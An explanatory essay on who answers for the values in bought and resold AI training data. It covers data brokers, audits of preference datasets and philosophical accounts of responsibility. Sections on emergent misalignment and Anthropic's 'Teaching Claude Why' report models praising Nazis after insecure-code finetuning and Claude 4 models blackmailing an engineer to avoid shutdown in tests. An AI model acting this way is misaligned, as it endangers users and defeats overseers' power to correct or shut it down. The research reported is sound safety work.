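# Who answers for the values in a purchased training dataset

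## How training datasets are made, sold and resold

A training dataset is a collection of text, images or other records from which a machine-learning model learns. AI developers, the companies and research groups that train models, get this data by copying public web pages, downloading free datasets, licensing archives from publishers, paying people to write or judge material, and buying records from intermediaries. The data can contain abuse, illegal images, one-sided portrayals of some groups of people and, occasionally, text that someone planted. A model that learns from it can reproduce any of this. It is hard to settle who should answer for that, largely because several other parties may have handled the data before the developer did, and each made choices about it.

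In the pretraining stage, a model takes in very large amounts of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure doesn't distinguish true text from false or decent text from vile, so the mixture of sources matters a great deal. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a research paper on small language models, describes a mixture of about 60 billion tokens, of which 40.2% came from DCLM, a web corpus (a training dataset gathered by automatically copying or indexing web pages), 11.9% from the discussion site Reddit, 8.8% from news and 8.1% from books. The researchers drew this mixture from two existing public collections, Dolma and Dolmino, whose contents other people had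 already selected.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then uses smaller, selected datasets to teach it particular conduct. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a typical order. The model goes through pretraining and two intermediate steps, then supervised finetuning, where it imitates sample answers, then preference tuning, and finally reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the training software rewards the better attempts. A single record probably affects the model far more in post-training than it would among the billions in pretraining, and prices are consistent with this. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) report in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that volume drives the value of pretraining data, while carefully curated post-training sets command a premium.

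Preference data, used for preference tuning, consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the answer a rater preferred marked in each pair. A developer can use the pairs to train a second model that scores answers, then train the assistant to earn high scores. Alternatively, direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Either way, the raters' preferences shape how the model answers. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined five open preference datasets, found that they differed in quality, and assembled a new one from selected parts of all five. According to the paper, most developers of the leading models do not disclose their own pairs.

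### From a forum post to a finished model

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) sorts the parties who control data into creators, hosts, aggregators and users. One organisation can fill all four roles, but when data comes from across the web, the creators and hosts may not know that anyone has collected their material. Commercial chains can have more than four links, and a hypothetical example shows where in the chain the choices are made.

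A training dataset might begin with a forum where, since 2009, members have asked one another for advice about money, illness, marriage and neighbours. The members are the original authors. Each decides what to write and sees the thread they are posting in, and almost none wrote with a language model in mind. The host is the company that runs the site. It sets the terms of service, moderates posts, and keeps records that no outsider sees, such as deleted posts and complaints. The crawler is the organisation whose software copies the pages. It chooses which sites to visit and whether to respect a site's request to keep out, but nobody there reads the forty million posts it copies.

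A curator is whoever selects, filters, labels or assembles the records in a dataset. Here a small research group takes the crawled copy, removes duplicates, non-English posts and posts containing any word on a blocklist, and keeps only posts that other members voted up. The remaining twelve million posts are the forum archive. The group has looked at a few thousand of them and at many charts. It could not read the whole archive, because one full-time reader spending ten seconds on each post would need about seventeen years.

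Next, a labelling firm takes 50,000 questions from the archive, pairs each one with two members' replies, and pays raters to mark the better reply. A rater sees one question, two replies and a page of instructions. The firm hires the raters and writes the instructions, so it has more influence over the outcome than any rater. Labelling is a form of curation, so the firm is also a curator.

A broker is anyone who sells or licenses a dataset, whether or not they made it. This one bundles the archive with the ratings, gives the bundle a new name and licenses it to three customers. It decides what to include, what to tell buyers and what to charge. It sees mostly the curator's description, the labelling firm's summary and a sample. Provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to it, is easily lost at this point. Jia, Oala and colleagues write in *A Sustainable AI Economy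 Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) that sellers who amass other people's data often strip out information about who produced it.

One of the three customers is a developer. It decides whether to buy, how heavily to weight the posts in pretraining, whether to use the ratings in post-training, and which tests the model must pass. It has the files and can search them, but it doesn't have the posts the curator discarded or the instructions the raters followed unless someone passed them along. The deployer, which puts the trained model to use, comes last. An insurer, for example, might build a customer helpline on the model. The insurer chooses the task and which members of the public will use the model, but it sees nothing of the forum. Sheh and Geappen observe that most vendors of large general-purpose models allow little or no tracing back up the chain, and that the people at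 the end of it tend to carry the most risk with the least information.

Reddit is the obvious real counterpart to the forum. Researchers can get its text from free collections, and Google pays the company for it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Reddit has also alleged in a lawsuit that brokers scrape and resell its text on an industrial scale. A developer could therefore receive both licensed and unlicensed copies of the same post.

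### What sellers sell

The best-known product is the licensed archive. A publisher or platform grants access to its text, pictures or recordings for a fixed period, keeps ownership, and can usually license the same material to others.

Anyone can get a raw web crawl for free, so sellers of cleaned web data charge for the work done on it. *Selling Training Data* (2026), an economics paper, describes a large industry that collects, labels and decontaminates data. Decontamination usually means removing test questions that would inflate a model's scores. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) lists curation, provenance, legality, authenticity and recency as qualities that can give a specialised dataset its own value. A buyer can check few of these by looking at the dataset's records.

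Customers tell labelling firms what data they want, and the firms find people to produce it, so the buyer helps determine what the data contains. Scale AI pays crowd workers to annotate customers' data, and Mercor hires specialists by the hour to produce new material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put Mercor's annual revenue at about $450 million in 2025. Preference data is largely made to order in this way.

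Companies' internal files are the newest kind of training data for sale. Early language models learned mostly from public text, but, as Gizmodo explains, models that act as agents need records of how work gets done. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet 科创板日报, illustrates the value of these files with an employee who can't log in. An IT ticket records the problem, a chat thread shows engineers debating the cause, an email gives the fix, and the code repository shows the change. Together, these records show a model how a problem is handled from start to finish. Data companies use them to build simulated workplaces, called "reinforcement-learning gyms", in which agents practise.

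The same report says that eight days after the startup Warmly announced its sale to a larger firm, Mercor offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code, documents and meeting transcripts. Warmly's founder refused, but others accept such offers. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of that magazine's reporting, one founder who closed his company got roughly $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace records. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up failed startups, brokered the sale. In November 2026 WIRED reported that brokers were pitching companies on selling emails, documents, chat messages and support tickets to AI labs, and Newsroom America notes that the pitches mentioned fees of up to $2 million. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin,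 2026) reports that SpaceX has discussed buying defunct startups' customer records to train its Grok models.

The largest sale on public record is of data from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. Google outbid Mercor with an offer of $10 million for the airline's internal data, including an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The flight attendants' union objected. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, reports that a bankruptcy judge approved the purchase on 17 November, after Google agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, remove identifying details from the rest, and let an independent assessor check the result. The buyer therefore took on much of the curator's work under pressure from the original authors' union, but most original authors have no union. Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians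 Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, reports that a bill in Washington state would forbid the sale of workplace records even if they are de-identified.

### The size of the market

Nobody has a reliable total. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas traced 78 deals from public announcements, company filings and press reports, found the market fairly concentrated, and set out the terms of 24 major ones struck between 2020 and 2025. They distinguish four ways of paying:

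- **Per unit.** Microsoft licensed non-fiction from HarperCollins at $5,000 a title, half of it for the author.
- **For access to a whole archive.** OpenAI agreed to give News Corp more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's own services, and Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year.
- **For a service**, such as annotating or cleaning data that already exists.
- **By commission**, for data that does not exist yet.

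The paper also lists free public datasets, which hold down the price of everything else, and implicit exchange, in which users of a free service sign away rights to what they write and the platform later sells it. Only 7 of the 24 deals paid the people who made the material.

Adding up the 24 entries on the list would not measure the market, because they include Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over unauthorised use of their books and a $14.3 billion purchase of a stake in Scale AI, neither of which is a data sale in the ordinary sense. The list also stops in 2025 and misses most of the trade in company files. 科创板日报 reports that Protege, a firm that helps companies judge whether their data is fit to sell, had handled at least $100 million in deals by August 2026, compared with about $30 million a year earlier.

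Jia and colleagues separately counted 73 public deals. News was the most common material, with 26 deals, followed by images, academic work and users' own posts. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only 16 deals had a disclosed price, for a total of $677.3 million. The News Corp contract alone would be more than a third of that. Six deals included any mention of sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. Both studies have authors who work at data companies and stand to gain from a bigger and better-organised market. This is a reason to be cautious about their proposals, but less so about their counts, which rest on public sources.

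### Free corpora, paid data and the missing evidence

Anyone with enough disk space can download a free web corpus, search it, publish what they find and trace a bad record to its source. The curator usually earns nothing from each copy and has no contract of sale with the people who download it, many of whom the curator will never hear of. A paid dataset is sold under a contract, and very often a duty of confidence prevents anyone but the seller and buyer from inspecting it.

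Even the buyer has trouble inspecting a dataset before paying for it. Anyone who can examine it fully can also copy it, so the seller has good reason to show only a sample. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox, and add that no inspection of the records can establish whether the seller had the right to sell them. The buyer of the forum archive therefore relies heavily on the broker's description and contractual promises.

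Most sales are private, and no public source shows which datasets each AI company trains on. As of August 2026, Allen and colleagues write, the leading labs had not explicitly confirmed buying from data brokers, despite several allegations and some preliminary evidence that they do. They also cite an estimate of $270 billion for the data-broker market in 2024, but that covers the whole brokerage business and isn't a measure of sales to AI companies. Many of the figures on sales of company files come from the firms that sell them. In April 2026 SimpleClosure's chief executive spoke of nearly 100 deals and over $1 million recovered for founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. By October the firm was reporting more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million by the end of the year. That may be real growth, but outsiders can't check the figures against the firm's accounts. The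 Spirit sale is so well documented because it went through a bankruptcy court, where a union could object and the terms went on file.

Most documented cases of harmful or manipulated training data concern free corpora, but those are the ones researchers can open. The absence of similar findings about paid datasets is therefore very weak evidence that their contents are better.

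## What it means for a dataset to embed values

People often say that a dataset embeds values, but they can mean at least four different things by it. They can mean that the records express certain values, that whoever selected the records favoured some kinds over others, that raters preferred certain answers, or that a model trained on the data comes to behave in a certain way. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true of a dataset when the others are false, as the hypothetical forum archive shows.

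### Four claims about the forum archive

Suppose a member asked whether to lend money to a brother who hadn't repaid the last loan. One reply said that family comes first, and another called the brother a parasite. Both replies express a view about what relatives owe each other, and anyone who has the archive can read them. These views are part of the content of the records, but even content takes some interpreting. If a member repeats her neighbour's racist insult to ask how she should respond, she adds the insult to the archive without endorsing it, and a word search can't distinguish her post from one the neighbour might have written.

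Selection is harder to see. If the research group's blocklist included words for parts of the body, it removed a question about pain after childbirth along with the pornography. No remaining post calls such questions indecent, but someone who thought so might have produced the same archive. Finding the gap requires comparing the archive with the crawled copy, or at least seeing the blocklist. Keeping only the posts that members voted up has a similar effect, since it selects what the forum's regulars liked. An unpopular view on divorce could be far rarer in the archive than it was on the forum.

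When one of the labelling firm's raters marks the family-first reply as better than the parasite reply, she records a comparison between two texts under one page of instructions. She may not think that family comes first. She may have disliked the insult, or thought both replies were bad and this one slightly less so. Her ratings also cover only the replies she is shown, so if neither suggests putting the loan in writing, they contain no evidence about whether people would have liked that advice.

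The remaining claim is about how the trained model behaves. When a customer phones the insurer's helpline and asks whether she has to tell her husband about a missed payment, the model's answer depends partly on the archive, but also on the rest of pretraining, on post-training and on the insurer's own instructions. Someone has to train and test the model to find out what it does. Most people care about this claim, and they look at content, selection and ratings mainly as clues to it. The evidence on how good those clues are is mixed so far.

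### Counting values in preference data

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the values in preference data directly. They mainly studied hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared pairs of replies written by a language model. The "rlhf" in its name stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training a model on such comparisons.

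To build a list of values, the team searched nine journals, most of them in philosophy, for the phrase "human value". They collected 2,361 articles and kept 120 that were relevant to AI. They identified each article's dominant value and grouped these values into seven categories. Five annotators then read 6,501 preferences from hh-rlhf and assigned each preference to one category. On a trial batch of 200 that all five read, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

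| Category | A conversation the annotators placed there | Share of 6,501 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | A user asks where to get a flu vaccination | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | A user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | A user plans to rob a dentist, and the assistant calls it a crime | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | A user invites a slur against Latinos, and the assistant declines | 7.61% |
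| Empathy and helpfulness | A user with anxiety wants to be more comfortable around people | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | A user asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | A user asks how to buy a slave, and the assistant asks if they are sure | 3.12% |

To cover more data than five people could read, the team trained a classifier on 80% of these annotations. They used RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that developers often use for sorting text. The classifier was right about 80% of the time on the remaining annotations, and when people checked 500 of its later classifications, they agreed with 84%. It did worst on empathy and well-being. The team then ran it on all of hh-rlhf and two other public datasets, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common category in all three datasets, and made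 up 78.17% of WebGPT Comparisons. The least common was justice and rights, at 1.76% of hh-rlhf, 0.17% of Alpaca GPT-4 and 0.04% of WebGPT Comparisons. Obi and colleagues concluded that all three datasets lean towards useful information and away from social and civic values.

One objection is that the counts reflect what users asked about. When a user asks which military branch is largest and gets a factual answer, the exchange doesn't show that a rater valued wisdom. The conversation about buying a slave was classified under justice because of the question, not the reply, which hardly defends anyone's rights.

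The study's own figures support the objection. Each pair in hh-rlhf has a chosen reply and a rejected one, and the classifier processed both. If it had detected what raters endorsed, the two groups should have differed, but their results were nearly the same. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, information seeking 31.71% and 31.82%, and justice and rights 1.76% of each. This may be partly because the classifier took in at most 128 tokens of each text, roughly a hundred words, and the two versions of an hh-rlhf conversation usually differ only in the last reply. In longer conversations it probably never reached the part that the raters were comparing. The audit made no comparisons in the other two datasets. It used the first of the two WebGPT answers, whether or not that answer had won, and the Alpaca records contained only one answer each.

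*Value Imprint* is a study of content, so it doesn't show that raters prefer knowledge to justice. It is still useful, because if about 3% of conversations touch on rights, raters had few chances to express a view about rights and a model has few examples to learn from. Obi and colleagues make much the same point about coverage, and accept that an uneven distribution doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. They also warn that their categories are mostly Western and that a different list would give different results. Their annotators found some content that percentages would not reveal. For example, when a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, one chosen reply suggested redefining the word "woman" and calling women "Wombo".

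### What raters can express, and what they do express

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem by analysing the difference between the two replies, so that a shared topic largely cancels out. They turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks these differences down into 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The features are the dataset's measurable preferences, the ways in which its replies differ enough for a rater to choose between them. To find the expressed preferences, the researchers use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning when length is held constant.

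The results conflict across seven datasets. In hh-rlhf, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between models' answers, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. Developers commonly mix preference datasets, and one who mixes these two trains on contradictory signals.

Reddit votes are the nearest real equivalent to the votes in the forum archive. On Reddit, slang and informal language raised a reply's chances by 7 points, a definite and unqualified answer by 8, and a joke in place of advice by 3. A curator who keeps only upvoted posts, probably to filter for quality, is also selecting to some extent for confidence and wit.

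Even a preference that annotators express may not reflect their values. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A model trained on these ratings could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

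Some ratings may not express a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compare raters with survey respondents who answer a political question one way and, months later, another, because they never had an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people can reliably tell a clearly good answer from a clearly bad one, but they doubt judgments about harm, neutrality or appropriateness, which are usually what people mean by a dataset's values.

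Training a scoring model on the ratings adds another source of error. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on hh-rlhf. Where AI labellers disagreed with the human raters, the scoring models failed to match the human choice in 26% of cases.

### Following values through Olmo's training

Few developers release enough material for outsiders to trace a model's behavior back to its data. But Olmo 3's developers published its training data and copies of the model from each stage, and in 2026 researchers used these to track the values of the seven-billion-parameter version.

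The researchers gave each copy of Olmo 43,960 queries. Each query called for an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265, and came with 14 sample answers that ranged from strongly opposing each value to strongly favouring it. A second language model used the samples to place Olmo's answer on both scales, and the value that scored higher won the match. The researchers then ranked the values with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank chess players. It gives each value a strength, and a value of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

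Most of the change in Olmo's values came in two stages of post-training. Straight after pretraining, Olmo complied with harmful requests, as expected of a model that only continues text. Supervised finetuning, which included examples written for safety, made it more cautious, and values such as "trauma responsiveness" rose. Direct preference optimization on pairs of answers then partly reversed this, lowering the cautious values and raising others such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". The finished model gave safety little priority. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because its tasks had answers that software could check and involved no further preferences.

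The preference pairs made Olmo less safe even though its developers had curated them, and a further experiment suggests one way this could happen. The researchers trained Olmo on the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, where the preferred reply is generally the safer of the two, and Olmo still became less safe. Their explanation is that even the preferred replies were much less safe than what Olmo would have written without training on this data. Training on the raters' choices therefore made the model worse by the raters' own standard, even though they had chosen sensibly between the replies they were shown.

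The researchers also tried to predict the shifts from the data alone. They represented each training example and each value as a direction in a space of numbers, then measured how closely the two lined up on average. They did this with embeddings of the text, with Olmo's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text), and with the adjustments that training would make to those activations. Most predictions beat chance, and 1% of a dataset was enough to make them. Embeddings worked better for supervised finetuning, and activations worked better for preference pairs. For a dataset of buggy code that lowered some safety-related values, the embeddings didn't help because the requests looked like ordinary programming, but the activations gave a moderate correlation.

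The researchers nevertheless call their results on prediction somewhat inconclusive, and suspect that their approximations were too simple. The methods failed on some training runs and couldn't predict how large a change would be. For many of the 265 values, the sample answers that scored highest were refusals, so a model that refuses more often scores higher on many values at once. The researchers rebuilt the test with queries that don't invite refusal, and the values still tended to move together. The methods may therefore predict mostly whether a model becomes more or less cautious, and only a little about the other values. A buyer who has only a broker's description and a sample is in a much weaker position than the researchers, who had the complete dataset and the model.

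### Narrow data with broad effects

In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests and answers in which the code had security flaws that the assistant never mentioned. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nothing in the training records was about Nazis or medicine, so searching them for those views would have turned up nothing.

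Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the effect on eight open models and thirteen finetuning datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the answers were responsible for it rather than the prompts. An audit that sorted examples by topic, as *Value Imprint* largely did, would have given both versions of a dataset nearly the same profile.

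The rates in this literature deserve some caution. According to Domingues and colleagues, most studies use between a handful and about fifty test questions, and the results vary with the judge and the cut-off score. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways, for example one mainly by deceiving and the other by giving dangerous instructions. Researchers also disagree about what causes the misbehavior. Some think finetuning strengthens a malicious persona that the model learned in pretraining. Others attribute it to the intent that the data implies, or to the mechanics of training.

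An early result that seemed to favour the explanation from intent has held up only in part. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user wanted it for educational purposes, and found no broad misalignment. This suggested that identical code teaches a model different things depending on how it is described. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version, does misbehave when a test question includes cues from the training requests.

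Dilution has a similar weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed 20% insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when they told it to format its answers as a Python string. A developer who reports that a model didn't pick up the values in a dataset has evidence only for the prompts that somebody tried.

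In a test similar to the forum archive case, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, finetuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. Both sets made the models broadly misaligned, but the lowest-voted answers did so more, so the voters' judgment evidently made some difference. There may not have been anything wrong with the highest-voted answers. Finetuning on material unlike the earlier safety training can make a model forget that training, and Zhang and colleagues note that this forgetting may be mixed up with emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, also produced misaligned models with harmless-looking false answers about arithmetic, cooking and sport.

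### Teaching reasons instead of actions

If bad data can have effects well beyond its subject, good data might too, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to use this. In fictional tests, models from the Claude 4 family had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that no dataset had encouraged the blackmail. Nearly all the safety data consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model acting through software tools, and in the unfamiliar setting the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, which include a good deal of science fiction about AI. On this account, the fault lay in how the data was selected, and nobody could have found what was missing by reading the records.

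The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the assistant always refused to act unethically. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the assistant still behaved well but also reasoned about its ethical obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%. With roughly 85 million tokens of such data, it reached about 1%. An auditor who recorded only what the assistant did would have scored the first two datasets the same.

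A third dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, looked quite different from the test. Three million tokens of it matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. The near-copies are risky because they improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Most of the advice data's effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step the rate was 19%. Separately, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

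Anthropic tested its own models on its own scenarios, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of these methods work. They also can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they didn't test. But they compared the datasets on the same model with the same tests, so the differences between datasets are more reliable than the final rates. Those differences suggest that the reasons expressed in a record can matter more than the action it describes.

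### Two buyers of the same abusive posts

The forum's host has kept the posts that its moderators deleted. Suppose it licenses 200,000 of the abusive ones to two customers. The first trains a chatbot to imitate them by predicting each next word. The second mixes them with ordinary posts, labels each post "abusive" or "acceptable", and trains a filter to predict the label. The same abusive posts help create a model that produces abuse and another that blocks it. Removing the abuse would make the dataset worthless to the second customer, because the filter needs examples of what to block.

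Some experiments lend some support to the view that a dataset's value lies entirely in how it is used. Movva and colleagues found pairs in the LMArena data in which voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed the preference labels on 1,000 of them without changing the answers. A scoring model trained on the original votes picked the right answer on 8.9% of a set of safety questions, where guessing would have given 25%. Training on the reversed labels raised this to 46.2%.

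*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive discussion site, to the pretraining data of a small model. Without further intervention, the model became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose. When the researchers also steered it away from toxic language by adjusting its activations as it wrote, adding 4chan made it less toxic than a model pretrained on clean data. The best share was about 10%, though it may well be different for a large commercial model. The same posts made the model more or less toxic depending on what the developer did after pretraining.

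A model's use determines whether it imitates abuse or catches it, but in either case, what it treats as abuse depends partly on which posts the moderators deleted. If they often removed posts in which Black members quoted insults they had received, the filter will learn to remove such posts too. If most of the deleted abuse was aimed at women, the filter may miss abuse aimed at disabled people, and the chatbot will mostly insult women. Neither customer chose this, and neither can correct it by changing the model's purpose, though whether it counts as a fault depends partly on that purpose.

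Datasets also differ in how much they leave to the buyer. The deleted posts could serve either customer equally well. In a set of preference pairs, one answer in each pair is marked as the one a model should move towards, and hardly anyone buys such a set to train a model the other way. Arguably, then, more of the value is already in the data when the firm sells it. Even so, Olmo became less safe after training on pairs whose preferred answers were the safer ones. The labelling firm can accurately describe its questions, instructions and raters' choices without knowing what a customer's model will do after training on them. The developer can find that out only by testing the trained model.

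## What it means to answer for a dataset

Suppose a customer phones the insurer's helpline about pain she has had since giving birth. The model's answer is that the pain is normal and will pass, so she waits, and three months later she needs surgery. An investigator traces part of the answer to the forum archive. The research group's blocklist had removed most of the posts in which women described such pain, because those posts contained words for parts of the body. Short replies telling the women not to worry contained no such words, so the blocklist didn't remove them. The labelling firm had told its raters to prefer definite answers. The developer never tested the model on medical questions, and the insurer let it answer them. In practice, investigators can rarely trace an answer this clearly, but even with all these facts it isn't obvious who is responsible.

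### Cause, answerability, blame and liability

The question is difficult partly because "responsible" can mean several things. It can mean only that someone helped to cause the harm. Thousands of forum members did that, including one who tried to comfort a stranger in 2011 by writing that everybody gets this pain and it clears up in a few months. The stranger could fairly have asked her how she knew, but it would be absurd to ask her to justify an insurer's helpline.

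Whoever is answerable for a choice is the one others can properly ask to explain and justify it. The research group is answerable for its blocklist. It may have a good explanation, for instance that a third of the crawled posts were pornographic spam. If the explanation is good enough, nobody has grounds to blame the group.

Blame requires a fault. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty conduct caused it. People also criticise faults that do no harm. For example, a broker that lies about the archive has behaved badly even if every customer deletes the data before training on it.

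Liability, a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, for example, the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate responsibility with liability. The distinction matters because a company can pay a settlement without explaining anything, and may have a lot to explain even if it owes nothing in law.

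### One kind of moral responsibility or three

Philosophers disagree about whether moral responsibility is a single thing. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that everyday moral practice contains three kinds of responsibility, and he developed the theory in a 2015 book, *Responsibility From the Margins*. Attributability concerns a person's character, which we respond to with admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns her judgement, so we can ask why she did one thing instead of another. Accountability concerns her regard for other people, and we respond to a lack of regard with anger.

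Shoemaker separates the three with examples. The mother of a serial killer can't stop caring about him, although she judges him worthless. Her love is attributable to her because it reflects who she is, but on Shoemaker's view she isn't answerable for it, because it doesn't rest on reasons she could defend. In another example, George gives his wife Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, although she drops hints about what she would like. Martha is disappointed and can ask him why, so he is answerable, but he isn't accountable because he hasn't broken any demand that defines a marriage. If George has affairs, Martha swings a golf club at him, holding him accountable for breaking such a demand.

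Accountability can also occur without the other two. Talbert (2016), reviewing the book, describes Shoemaker's case of someone who slights another person on a whim. The slight shows a lack of regard but reveals nothing about the offender's character. Shoemaker also suggests that some adults with mild intellectual disabilities have too little capacity for moral judgement to deserve criticism for judging badly, yet can fully feel what they have done to someone.

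These distinctions apply imperfectly to the forum archive. The regulars' votes favoured posts that were harsh about people in debt, which may reflect on their character, but none of them chose this as a policy they could be expected to defend. The research group is answerable for its blocklist, though it slighted nobody. A broker that knowingly sells members' confessions about their illnesses shows disregard for those members, and their anger would be fitting. But accountability in Shoemaker's sense requires empathy, which a company doesn't have, so the members would have to direct their anger at the people who work there.

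Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She imagines that Martha finally loses her temper and tells George that she doesn't like carnations. George is the same man doing the same thing, so Martha's anger can't have given him a new kind of responsibility. On Smith's view, the affairs deserve a stronger reaction because they are a worse failure.

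Smith's account covers omissions. She holds people answerable for much of what they fail to notice, because such failures generally reflect what they consider important. Nobody in the research group decided to exclude questions about childbirth, but it didn't occur to anyone to check, and on Smith's view the group is also answerable for that. Whether the failure was serious enough to deserve blame is a separate question, and the disagreement with Shoemaker makes little practical difference to it.

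Writers on AI often use "accountability" in yet another sense, from the political scientist Mark Bovens. For Bovens, an accountable party has to explain and justify itself to a body that can question it, judge it and perhaps punish it. This sense adds an audience and consequences to answerability. The injured customer has a strong claim to be part of that audience, but she has no dealings with the research group and has probably never heard of it.

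### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people contribute to a result. Writing about government officials, he rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame the person at the top or the whole group. He thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each person by whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted under compulsion or in ignorance.

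Responsibility for an outcome can be traced to individuals if the outcome is described narrowly. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) gives the example of a massive oil spill. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage as a whole, but possible to name those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, nobody in the archive's chain alone caused the customer's surgery, but someone wrote the blocklist, and someone decided to publish the archive without checking what the list had removed.

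Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be at fault for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, because some mistakes are so common that any competent official should take precautions against them. Using a word list that catches innocent posts is surely one of the most common mistakes in filtering text, so the research group can't excuse itself by saying it didn't expect this one.

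Even so, Thompson accepts that a disaster can do more harm than its contributors deserve blame for. He therefore proposes assigning some responsibility in advance. After a failure, investigators should identify the individual errors and the defects in the organisation, and specific people should then take on the job of watching for those defects. If the failure recurs, everyone will know whom to ask. An AI developer could do this by naming one employee who must approve every dataset before training. But Thompson's overseers work inside an organisation or answer to a government that can appoint them. The archive passed through half a dozen separate organisations, and none of them could appoint an overseer for the rest.

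### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and added three other barriers to accountability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues have since updated all four for machine learning. Each barrier has a counterpart in the forum archive.

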